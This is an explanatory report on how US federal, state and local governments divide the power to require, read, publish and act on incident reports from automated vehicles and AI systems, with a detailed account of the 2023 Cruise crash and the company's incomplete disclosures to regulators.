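# Which level of government sees incident reports from deployed AI systems

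## Who can demand, read, publish and act on an incident report

An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event involving a deployed system, which the system's operator or developer sends to a government. The event might be a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a delivery drone coming down in a back yard, or an intruder using an AI model to get into a hospital's network. In the United States, no single rule determines which official receives the report. It depends on the kind of system, the place and the harm, and for some events no official receives one.

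Most experience with incident reporting so far comes from automated vehicles. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can do the whole driving task, at least within set conditions such as a mapped district or dry weather. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and an ADS is Level 3 or above. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of vehicles with an ADS to the federal road safety agency under its Standing General Order. The question of who can demand, read, publish and act on reports also arises for drones and advanced AI models, but it involves other agencies and, for AI models, much newer laws.

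### Three levels of government

Federal agencies act nationwide, but only with the powers Congress has given them. The three relevant here are all in the U.S. Department of Transportation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicles and their equipment, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees commercial trucks and buses, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees flight, including drones.

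States can write traffic law or order a company to report an accident without federal permission, so long as no federal law prevents it. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service legal primer for members of Congress, explains that states hold a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, called the "police power", which the federal government lacks. A state can also split the work among its agencies. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it.

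Cities and counties have only the powers their state allows. Some states give cities wide authority over local affairs, called home rule, while others spell out what a city may do. San Francisco runs its own streets, buses, police and fire department, but it has "little control or oversight" of the automated vehicles on those streets, according to the *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the city's transportation planning body.

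### Four separate powers

A government may have any of four powers over incident reports. It may be able to require them by placing a company under a reporting duty, a legal obligation to send incident reports to a named agency. It may have access, which here means the ability to read a report that the company sent to a different government. It may also be able to publish what a report contains, or to act on it by ordering a recall, suspending a permit or closing a street.

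An invented case shows how these powers can be split among levels of government. A driverless delivery van owned by a company called Corvane stalls in front of the doors of a fire station in the town of Millford, and an engine leaves eleven minutes late. State law requires Corvane to file a written report with a private safety institute, which gives the state only yearly totals, so the state can demand the report but can't read it. A federal research office can read every file at the institute, but it must keep them secret and has no authority over Corvane. The county receives a copy with the street, the time and the company's explanation blacked out. It may post that copy on its website, but it has no right to see the original and no authority over the van. Millford receives no report, but state law lets the town regulate its own curbs. The next morning its traffic department bans Corvane's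 vans from stopping on that block, based on what the fire captain saw.

Governments usually have several of the powers to demand, read, publish and act on incident reports, but not all of them. Since January 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission has required robotaxi operators to report mileage, collisions, complaints, citations and stoppages. But the companies asked for confidential treatment, the first reports came out heavily redacted, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that the commission's website listed such requests as "under review" going back more than three years. In August 2025, under rules that California has since revised, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could revoke a company's permit for driving outside the approved conditions, but its permits for commercial deployment did not require companies to report data.

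Each level of government can also take different actions. NHTSA can investigate a defect and oversee a recall of every vehicle that has it, wherever the vehicle drives. A state can take away a company's permit to operate there, as California did to the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. A city can close a lane or tow a car if state law allows it. They therefore need different facts, such as the software version and sensor logs for a recall, or the street corner and time of day for a lane closure.

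### Who regulates what

For road vehicles, the federal government regulates the machine and the states regulate its use. NHTSA set out this division in its 2017 guidance for state legislatures, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, and the Department of Transportation's national strategy of September 3, 2026 leaves it unchanged, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026).

| Subject | Who regulates it | What that covers |
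|---|---|---|
| Vehicle design | Federal (NHTSA) | Safety standards, defect investigations, recalls |
| Vehicle operation | States | Licensing, registration, traffic law, insurance and liability |
| Airspace | Federal (FAA) | Where and how drones may fly |
| Land use | Cities and counties, under state law | Where a drone depot or landing pad may stand |
| AI models | No general federal statute; several state laws | Duties on developers of the most advanced models, such as those in California's SB 53 |

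Interstate trucking does not fit the vehicle rows because FMCSA already regulates how commercial trucks operate, including inspections and drivers' hours, and federal law displaces state law on truck safety. A House bill would confirm that this also holds for driverless trucks, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite the title, the 62 to 2 vote in May 2026 was by a committee, not the full House.

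Driving software poses a more basic problem for this division, because it is equipment that does a driver's job. The trade publication Heavy Duty Trucking reports that under the 2026 strategy, NHTSA will continue to regulate automated driving systems as motor vehicle equipment. But a robotaxi that runs a red light has also broken a state traffic law. Fischer notes that under the strategy, the Department regards a traffic violation by an automated vehicle as possible evidence of a defect, so the federal and state governments both have a proper use for the same facts.

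The division of regulatory duties also does not determine who receives reports. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA strongly encouraged states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving to the Department alone. It also advised them to set up procedures for companies to report crashes "and other roadway incidents" to police and first responders. The agency evidently saw no contradiction between federal control of design and reporting to local responders. However, the guidance is voluntary, and NHTSA is preparing a successor that Fischer expects to cover dealings with emergency responders.

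### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government's law displaces a state or local law. Federal preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes the laws of the United States "the supreme Law of the Land", and it takes three forms.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state or local law. One example is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that would bar states and cities from demanding crash reports that companies must already submit to a new federal database, according to *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley.

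Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that courts infer Congress left the states no room to regulate it. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety and locomotive equipment.

Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. A state ban on a device that a federal standard requires would fail on the first ground, and a state rule that disrupted a system Congress meant to be uniform could fail on the second.

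Every form of federal preemption turns on what Congress intended, so a state reporting duty can be preempted even if the reports are useful and no other government collects them. Courts sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' police powers, but the Congressional Research Service finds that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. Until a court rules on a particular state reporting law or Congress makes its intent clear, it is hard to predict whether the law will survive.

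Whether Congress should preempt state law is a separate, long-running debate. Supporters of broad preemption point to uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can try out different policies and that their officials are closer to the voters. On July 22, 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for national data-sharing and a voluntary pilot program for automated vehicles "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws," as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). State transportation officials accept federal control of vehicle design but want states and localities to remain the main authorities on the rules of the road, according to an editor's note in the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. A draft federal bill from June would preempt state laws related to AI development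 for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, written in the summer, described a federal law on automated vehicles as unlikely in the current session of Congress.

### The mismatch between authority and harm

A mismatch occurs when one level of government has the data or the authority and another bears the harm. San Francisco has had one with robotaxis for several years. Robotaxis made 3,576 passenger trips there in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024, and companies reported 681 collisions in the city to NHTSA between July 2021 and mid-May 2025. The city also has to deal with robotaxis that stop in a traffic lane or in front of a fire engine. The federal order does not require companies to report these stoppage events when nothing is hit.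 The San Francisco County Transportation Authority points out that the order also leaves out mileage, traffic violations and obstruction of emergency crews. State regulators do collect data on stoppages, but the reports are heavily redacted before they reach the public. The fire department knows when a robotaxi blocks one of its engines, because its own crew is on board. But the city does not have the mileage data, so it cannot tell whether such failures are rare or common.

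The authority was arguing for a larger local voice, so its complaints about state regulators are those of an interested party. Its account of the gap in the federal order is easier to trust because the order's wording is public. The gap has also drawn attention in Congress. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Representative Lori Trahan called for more data on "unexpected stoppages and how they affect first responders" at a January hearing on the SELF DRIVE Act. She cited a blackout in San Francisco during which cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped and blocked traffic.

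By the following July, traffic jams on Independence Day had added to the city's grievances, and its mayor had to turn to Congress for a rule. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who came into office promoting Waymo's spread as good for San Francisco, publicly backed a bill to restrict automated vehicles around first responders (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Supporters of the bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, say it would set nationwide standards to keep the vehicles from impeding emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders*).

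The state harmed in an AI incident may not be the state that receives the report. Suppose an intruder uses a model built in California to help shut down a hospital in Ohio. A California agency may receive a report under that state's law, but Ohio, if it has no such law, has no right to see it.

Sending incident data to local governments where the harm occurs would not solve every problem, though. A city that learned of each stalled robotaxi within an hour could reroute its fire engines, but it could not force a change to the robotaxi's software. NHTSA, which can force that change, might never hear of the stall.

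### Four views on who should receive the reports

Some people want companies to report to only one federal agency. The same agency could then require reports and order recalls, and companies would not have to describe the same crash several times in different formats.

Defenders of separate state reports reply that a state that grants permits should be able to ask its own questions and set its own deadlines. Their position is strongest for AI models, because a state reporting duty may be the only one that applies.

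Advocates of direct city access want local governments to see incident data without depending on what a state agency chooses to pass on or a company agrees to disclose.

Under the remaining proposal, a company would file one report that several governments could read. States and cities would gain access to it but give up some or all of their power to demand separate reports.

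## The case for one federal recipient

A robotaxi company generally runs the same driving software in every city it serves. If that software misestimates a cyclist's speed in Phoenix, it will make the same error in Atlanta, and one update can correct both fleets. Supporters of reporting to a single federal agency therefore argue that a software defect is a national problem even when the first crash is local, and that extra reports to states and cities raise costs without providing new information.

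### The industry's uniformity argument

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers, their suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, told NHTSA in May 2026 that it objects to the Standing General Order in its current form. But it would support a national data repository under NHTSA that "prohibited separate reporting requirements at the State and Local level."

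The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, makes a broader complaint in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026). It counts thirty-four states with laws on automated vehicles and warns that this patchwork could limit deployment, compromise safety and erode public trust. In its entry on automated driving in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned regulations, the Department of Transportation also complains that companies must navigate "a patchwork of State laws and regulations" to put their vehicles on the road.

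Only the Alliance discusses incident reports. The Chamber and the Department object to differing state rules in general, and a state law on automated vehicles may set insurance minimums or licensing conditions without requiring incident reports. The thirty-four laws therefore don't necessarily all require reports, and the Chamber doesn't say how many states do.

The Alliance's evidence on cost is more specific, but it concerns the federal order. A carmaker has to examine every crash it hears about to decide whether the crash qualifies, so its reports reflect only part of the work. Under an older federal program, early warning reporting, carmakers sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices of deaths, injuries and property damage a year between 2018 and 2022. The Alliance expects this work to grow as Level 2 systems spread. These systems steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver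 must keep watching the road. About half of new vehicles offered one by the 2025 model year. The Alliance disputes NHTSA's estimate of the order's cost and gives no cost estimate for state or local reports.

Its description of the work shows that a second recipient would burden companies mainly if it used different definitions. If a state adopted the federal definitions, a company could send it the same report with almost no extra work. If the state instead counted every contact, however slight, the company would have to sort its crashes again under the state's rules.

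Consumer Reports, a testing and advocacy group, also supports federal collection, but for a different reason than the industry does. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes mandatory incident reporting as essential to the agency's safety work. The Alliance wants NHTSA to collect less.

### What the Standing General Order requires

Under section 30166 of title 49 of the United States Code, part of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, NHTSA may "require, by general or special order, any person to file ..." It first used this power for driving automation in June 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which is narrower than earlier versions. NHTSA issued the order on April 24, 2025. It took effect on June 16 and lasts for three years from the date of issue.

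The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. These include automakers such as Ford and General Motors, parts suppliers such as Bosch, and truck-automation developers such as Aurora. Car owners, independent dealers and governments have no duty to report. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. The Alliance argues that NHTSA should have proposed a regulation and taken public comment instead of using an order, because reporting will soon cover most new vehicles.

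Under the order, a crash is a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated vehicle does not have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and the two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi has contributed to a crash and its operator may have to report it.

The order also covers crashes that happen shortly after the automation stops. It applies if the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended, and it counts failed attempts to switch the system on. Without this rule, a crash two seconds after the system handed back control would not appear in the federal record. The Alliance wants to shorten the window to five seconds, as in European rules. A crash twelve seconds after a driver took over would then go unreported.

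Deadlines depend on the harm and on the kind of system:

| What the crash involved | Systems covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an air bag deployment | ADS and Level 2 | Five calendar days after the company learns of it |
| A vehicle towed away | ADS only | Five calendar days after the company learns of it |
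| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | ADS only | 15th of the following month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | ADS only | 15th of the following month |

An operator does not have to report a crash in which a human driver bumps its stationary robotaxi and leaves a $600 scratch, but it must report the crash if the robotaxi does the bumping. The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news article or a lawsuit, and the company cannot wait until it has verified the facts. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

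NHTSA gave its reasons for this design in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), its case to the White House budget office for extending the collection. The agency found its early warning program too slow and too narrow for the purpose. Companies file those reports quarterly, the reports do not identify vehicles with driving automation, and a death counts only if someone has already made a claim or alleged a defect. NHTSA wants reports of serious crashes within five days because it fears that valuable evidence could disappear if it waits longer. It wants reports of minor crashes monthly because companies can change the software over the air at any time.

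Most of what companies submit becomes public. According to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, anyone can download files with the company's name, the vehicle model, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit and a narrative of the crash. NHTSA removes personal details and the day of the month. Companies may claim only three items as confidential business information, which the agency must keep from the public: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its approved operating conditions, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds a properly claimed item until its chief counsel rules on the request.

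This favors the federal recipient, given how heavily companies redacted their first robotaxi reports to California's utilities commission. But an outsider would most need those same three items to trace a string of crashes to one software release. A state engineer working from the public file often cannot make that connection, though NHTSA can.

### From a report to a recall

NHTSA collects the reports to find defects, which are faults that pose an unreasonable safety risk and that the manufacturer must fix through a recall. Staff check the reports for common patterns and for crashes that deserve a closer look. They can then question the company and open a defect investigation, which may end in a recall. NHTSA describes the order as a primary source of information about possible defects in these systems, though it notes that most companies contact it directly after a particularly serious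 crash.

A 2026 recall had the national reach that supporters of a single federal recipient have in mind. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A city could at most have kept the cars away from its own work sites. The role of crash reports in the recall is unclear. A car that speeds through a construction zone without hitting anything has not crashed, so NHTSA's reporting order would not have required its operator to report the event. The agency can still investigate such incidents if it learns of them another way.

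*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that on July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, and some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency treated this as a shortcoming of the technology and told developers to bring solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of that month. The letter set no performance standard and named no company.

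Both episodes support the claim that a national agency can recognize a problem in several places and confront every developer at once. They are weaker evidence that the crash reports are useful, because the order does not cover events without a collision.

### Why pooling reports finds rare defects sooner

The best argument for sending every report to one place is that a single city may see too few similar crashes to detect a shared fault quickly. Suppose a software fault causes one crash every 5 million miles, and the fleet in one city drives 1 million miles a month. That city can expect 0.2 such crashes a month. One crash may look like bad luck, so suppose investigators need three similar ones before they suspect a common cause. On average, the city will wait 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 months for the third.

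Now suppose the same software drives 20 million miles a month nationwide. The national fleet would average four of these crashes a month and would be expected to reach its third in 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 months, or about 23 days.

The averages understate the difference because rare events arrive irregularly. If the crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, they follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing any particular number of them in a given period:

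| | One city's fleet | National fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven per month | 1 million | 20 million |
| Expected crashes per month from the fault | 0.2 | 4 |
| Average wait for the third crash | 15 months | 23 days |
| Chance of at least three crashes within three months | 2% | Over 99% |

The city also has a 9 percent chance of seeing no such crash in a year, and it could then reasonably conclude that the vehicles have no fault. On average, the city would take 15 months to reach its third crash. In that time the national fleet would have about 60 crashes, 57 of them elsewhere. An agency that received every report could open an investigation before most of those crashes happened.

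A government pool of crash reports is useful even though each company knows about all its own crashes, because a company may not notice a pattern or may be slow to admit one. A federal agency can also compare companies. If two robotaxi operators buy the same faulty sensor, each may see a single odd crash, and only someone reading both sets of reports will connect the two crashes.

Pooling works as long as NHTSA receives every report, even if states and cities also receive copies. The pooling argument therefore supports having a federal recipient, but the case for making it the only one rests on the burden of duplicate reports, for which the evidence is much weaker.

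### Faults that appear in only one city

Some faults need a local trigger, and these can be easier to detect in one city's reports than in national ones. Suppose the city in the example has several underpasses that flood, and the software mistakes standing water for wet pavement. The fault causes one crash per 500,000 miles in that city, or two a month, and none elsewhere.

The underpass fault's two crashes a month average one per 10 million miles when spread over 20 million national miles. The general fault from the earlier example causes four a month nationwide, so an agency that ranked problems by national totals would address it first. In the flooding city, however, the underpass fault is ten times as common as the general one. Local officials would probably notice it within weeks, because their own crews keep returning to the same underpasses.

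An analyst in Washington could recover the pattern by sorting the reports by city. San Francisco's transportation authority used the federal data to count the collisions on its own streets. But the data don't allow a comparison of rates, because the order leaves out mileage and fleet size. Two crashes a month is a higher rate for a fleet that drives 1 million miles than for one that drives 8 million. NHTSA warns readers that it has not adjusted the crash counts for fleet size or mileage.

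The Alliance also argues that the figures are of limited use for analysis because they lack this context, but none of its requested changes would add mileage. The changes would end reporting for Level 2 systems and for minor property damage, shorten the 30-second window and relax the deadline.

If a flooded underpass traps a car without a collision, the federal file has no record of it, so sorting the file won't find it.

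Defenders of a single federal recipient have a good answer for at least some of these faults. Roads flood in many cities, and a company that is expanding will sooner or later send the same software to another place that floods. Reports from the first city could protect the second if someone responsible for both reads them. This argument is weaker for a fault that depends on one odd junction or an unusual streetcar layout. The useful remedy there may be to keep vehicles off a single block, and city staff are best placed to see the need. A federal recipient could cover both kinds of fault if it also collected mileage and noncrash events by location.

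### The Department's 2026 strategy and planned rules

The federal government has not adopted the industry's position in full. The Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy (*America Leads*, 2026) covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030 and replaces a series of policy statements going back to 2016. It is guidance and creates no binding duties. Its four goals are safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation, and highway corridors that let vehicles cross state lines easily.

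It keeps federal crash reporting in place. Fischer writes that reporting duties, defect investigations and recall powers remain in force, and advises fleet operators to keep tracking state licensing, insurance and traffic law separately. The Department also promises to keep bringing federal, state and local regulators together.

The strategy's data-sharing plans serve a different purpose from incident reporting. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, explains that the Department wants states and companies to agree on common data formats for the corridors, so that vehicles can receive news of emergency closures, work zones and lane shifts. That information goes from governments to vehicles, the opposite direction from incident reports, and a common format for road closures would not give a state access to those reports.

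Under the strategy, according to Lockridge, the Department will encourage states to be more consistent but will not preempt their traditional authority over the rules of the road. Secretary Duffy's July letter requesting a preemptive pilot program does not contradict this, because the strategy describes what the Department will do under its existing powers and Duffy was asking Congress for new ones. The letter also called for mandatory safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks inside a company.

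A planned NHTSA rule on how well automated vehicles drive is the change most likely to affect incident data. The agency intends to define "behavioral competencies", the driving skills that a system must have, and to test them in objective and repeatable ways. It would also choose metrics to predict and track the safety outcomes tied to each skill. The Unified Agenda listed a first request for public comment for October 2026. The Department cites section 30166, which also supports the Standing General Order, as one source of authority for the rule, so NHTSA could include a reporting duty in it. Tracking outcomes for each skill would also require data that the order does not collect, such as miles driven.

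The Department expects the rule to replace differing state approaches to judging safety, but the Agenda entry lists no level of government as affected. That may only reflect how early the plan is, because a national test would surely affect states that now review a company's safety case before issuing a permit.

Work on driverless car equipment is moving faster. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed specifications, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only an automated system can drive (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). Congress may have to make any changes to the reports themselves. Souweidane (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that lawmakers' options include changing the data requirements for automated vehicles, leaving federal policy as it is, scaling it back, and considering a larger role for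 states and localities.

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, aims to finish the performance rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal. The Standing General Order expires in April 2028 unless the agency extends it again. If NHTSA lets it lapse, companies could go for months without a federal duty to report individual crashes promptly. If there were only one recipient, no state or city would be entitled to ask for those reports instead.

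## The case for separate state reports on automated vehicles

California has already planned for the end of the federal order. In April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules requiring companies to send the state the same crash reports they send to NHTSA. If NHTSA rescinds its order, companies must keep filing with the DMV on the June 2025 terms. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* covers rescission and doesn't mention expiry, but it makes the June 2025 version part of state law, so the duty would probably survive a lapse in 2028 too.

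Supporters of separate state reports start with a comparison to driver licensing. A state learns about a human driver's conduct from police and courts, and it can take the driver's license away. Supporters argue that a state that lets software drive needs comparable information about the software. An agency that learns nothing about a company after issuing it a permit can't tell whether the company is following the permit's terms, so the permit has little value.

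The case for separate state reports would hold even if NHTSA did its job perfectly. NHTSA looks for defects in a vehicle, while state officials have to decide whether a company's permit should let it keep running that vehicle at night, in the rain or in a dense downtown.

### How a California permit produces data

A state can use permits to get data from beyond its borders. In California, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it may apply to deploy commercially. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A truck developer may drive up to 400,000 of the heavy-vehicle miles in other states, but only if it gives California all the reports that in-state miles would require.

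The application is the first source of data. The company submits its test mileage, copies of its federal crash reports from the past year, and records of hard braking and of driverless vehicles that got stuck. It also describes its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to operate.

Once the company has a permit, it files regular reports:

| Subject | While testing | In commercial deployment |
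|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Full federal report, on the federal deadlines | Full federal report, on the federal deadlines |
| Miles driven in automated mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures that made a human take over | Monthly, for vehicles with a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 vehicles |
| Stuck driverless vehicles | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | None after the permit application |

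The crash rule requires the "full content" of the federal report, including the three items that companies may ask NHTSA to keep from the public. With those items, a state engineer can connect several crashes to one software release.

The mileage reports fill a gap in the federal file by letting the DMV calculate crash rates. But the rule requires miles per vehicle, not per city, so a local rate would still take some guesswork.

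The hard-braking reports cover events that come before a crash or never lead to one. The California DMV counts any braking that slows a test vehicle by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) at more than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least half a second. The road must have a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The company reports what kind of object triggered the braking, and one option is "no recognized object." Repeated reports of that kind would suggest that a car brakes when nothing is in its way. Under the federal order, the operator would not have to report this braking until it contributed to a crash.

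The DMV can then require sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before a collision, which companies must keep for three years. It can also demand information about an incident it learned of from a local agency, the public or an online video, and ask about every other incident of the same type. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to the company, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

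If the answers are bad, the DMV can now shrink the company's fleet, cut its hours or area of operation, or require a person on board. Previously, it had to choose between doing nothing and suspending the permit. It can still suspend a permit if a company ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers, and can do so immediately if the company has misrepresented something about safety.

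These rules are new, and the first quarterly reports from commercial fleets should cover July to September 2026. A California State Assembly (2026) background paper for a June hearing on the rules called them the most significant changes since 2018, when the DMV first allowed driverless testing and deployment.

### Why California stopped collecting disengagements

California's best-known data used to be its disengagement reports. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode after the technology failed or when safe operation required it. Companies testing in the state had to record each disengagement.

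In 2026, the California DMV dropped its old rule on reporting driver takeovers because it concluded that the reports did not provide meaningful safety insights. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the rule covered routine and precautionary takeovers, and that stakeholders had asked for a narrower measure. Companies now report a takeover only when the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably.

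The old definition was narrower than the DMV's description of it, since it covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. But companies judged for themselves what safety required, so a cautious company could look worse than a careless one. The new measure is harder to inflate, though it may miss important cases. If a test driver takes the wheel because the software misjudged a cyclist, but nothing is broken, there may be no system failure to report.

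### The second California permit

The Public Utilities Commission requires companies with its permit for paid rides to file separate reports, which overlap with the DMV's on collisions, mileage and stoppages. One robotaxi collision in San Francisco can therefore lead to filings with NHTSA, the DMV and the commission. The commission can also send a company questions about a single event, as it did after the Cruise crash.

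### Texas and Florida

Texas asks companies for assurances before they start running automated vehicles commercially. They also need an authorization from the state's motor vehicle department, a requirement that became enforceable on May 28, 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, an automated driving system that is switched on counts as the vehicle's operator under traffic law.

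To get an authorization from the Texas DMV, a company must show that its vehicles comply with traffic law, carry a recording device, use a driving system that meets federal law, and can reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a safe stop, if the system fails, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). These requirements describe the vehicle at the time of application. To learn how it behaves afterwards, the department opened an online process for public complaints about serious safety concerns, which it announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

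Complaints come from people who saw something frightening, such as a truck drifting across a lane. These people won't notice that the same truck's braking has become slightly slower since the last software update, because only the company has that data. Complaints also don't include mileage, so a large fleet will look worse than a small one.

Florida requires even less. Under its 2019 law, a company needs no state permit to run a vehicle without a human driver. After a crash, the owner can meet its duties at the scene by promptly contacting the police. State officials rely mostly on police records and NHTSA's public file.

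### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best test of the case for state reports is an accident in San Francisco on the evening of October 2, 2023. A Nissan driver, who then fled, hit a woman who was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and directed the car to pull out of traffic with the woman trapped underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet at about 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

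The fullest account of what followed is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. The firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing on GM's. The report's timeline is based largely on messages sent at the time, so it is easier to trust than the firm's interpretation of motives.

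By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. Early news coverage had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting that. Staff decided to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. They did not plan to mention the dragging themselves.

| Who Cruise contacted on October 3 | What officials saw or heard | When they received the full video |
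|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 a.m. | Full video over a poor connection; no mention of dragging | Asked for nothing further |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Video that kept cutting out; no mention of dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed: most of Cruise's staff recalled playing the full video, while the DMV recalled one that ended at the first stop; no mention of dragging | October 13 |
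| Utilities commission, about 12:30 p.m. | Phone call; no mention of dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | October 19 |
| City transportation agency, police and fire, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, played as many as six times; Cruise confirmed the movement when asked | Watched it that afternoon |

The Standing General Order also required Cruise to file written reports with NHTSA, with details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, which left it out. In the second report, on October 10, Cruise repeated the narrative and told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise added the dragging only on November 3, after GM urged it to.

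The DMV received no written narrative of the crash. Cruise understood the state's collision form to apply only to vehicles under a testing permit, and this car was operating under a deployment permit. The company did file a state accident form, but that form covers insurance and has no space for a narrative. The DMV, which had licensed the car, therefore depended on a video call for its account of the worst crash in Cruise's history.

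The DMV later complained that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On October 10 it asked Cruise in writing for the complete footage. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute recording without the camera angles that best showed the dragging, and DMV officials insisted on the original. At a meeting on October 16, state officials accused Cruise of misleading them.

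On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, effective immediately. It cited the car's behavior after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose that behavior, which the DMV considered a hindrance to its oversight. Cruise could still test with people behind the wheel. Within days Cruise paused driverless service in every market, and on November 2 it filed a recall with NHTSA covering 950 vehicles.

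After the suspension, Cruise announced that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The utilities commission disagreed because it had not received that video until October 19, and in December it ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and provide better data on collisions. In 2024 the commission approved a settlement with a penalty of $112,500.

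The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations by January 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

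### What the DMV contributed in the Cruise case

NHTSA, not the DMV, discovered the dragging. It had the full video within hours of the crash briefing, ten days before the DMV did, and one of its officials told Cruise on October 13 that the agency had learned of the dragging by watching the video. NHTSA would therefore have found out what happened without the DMV.

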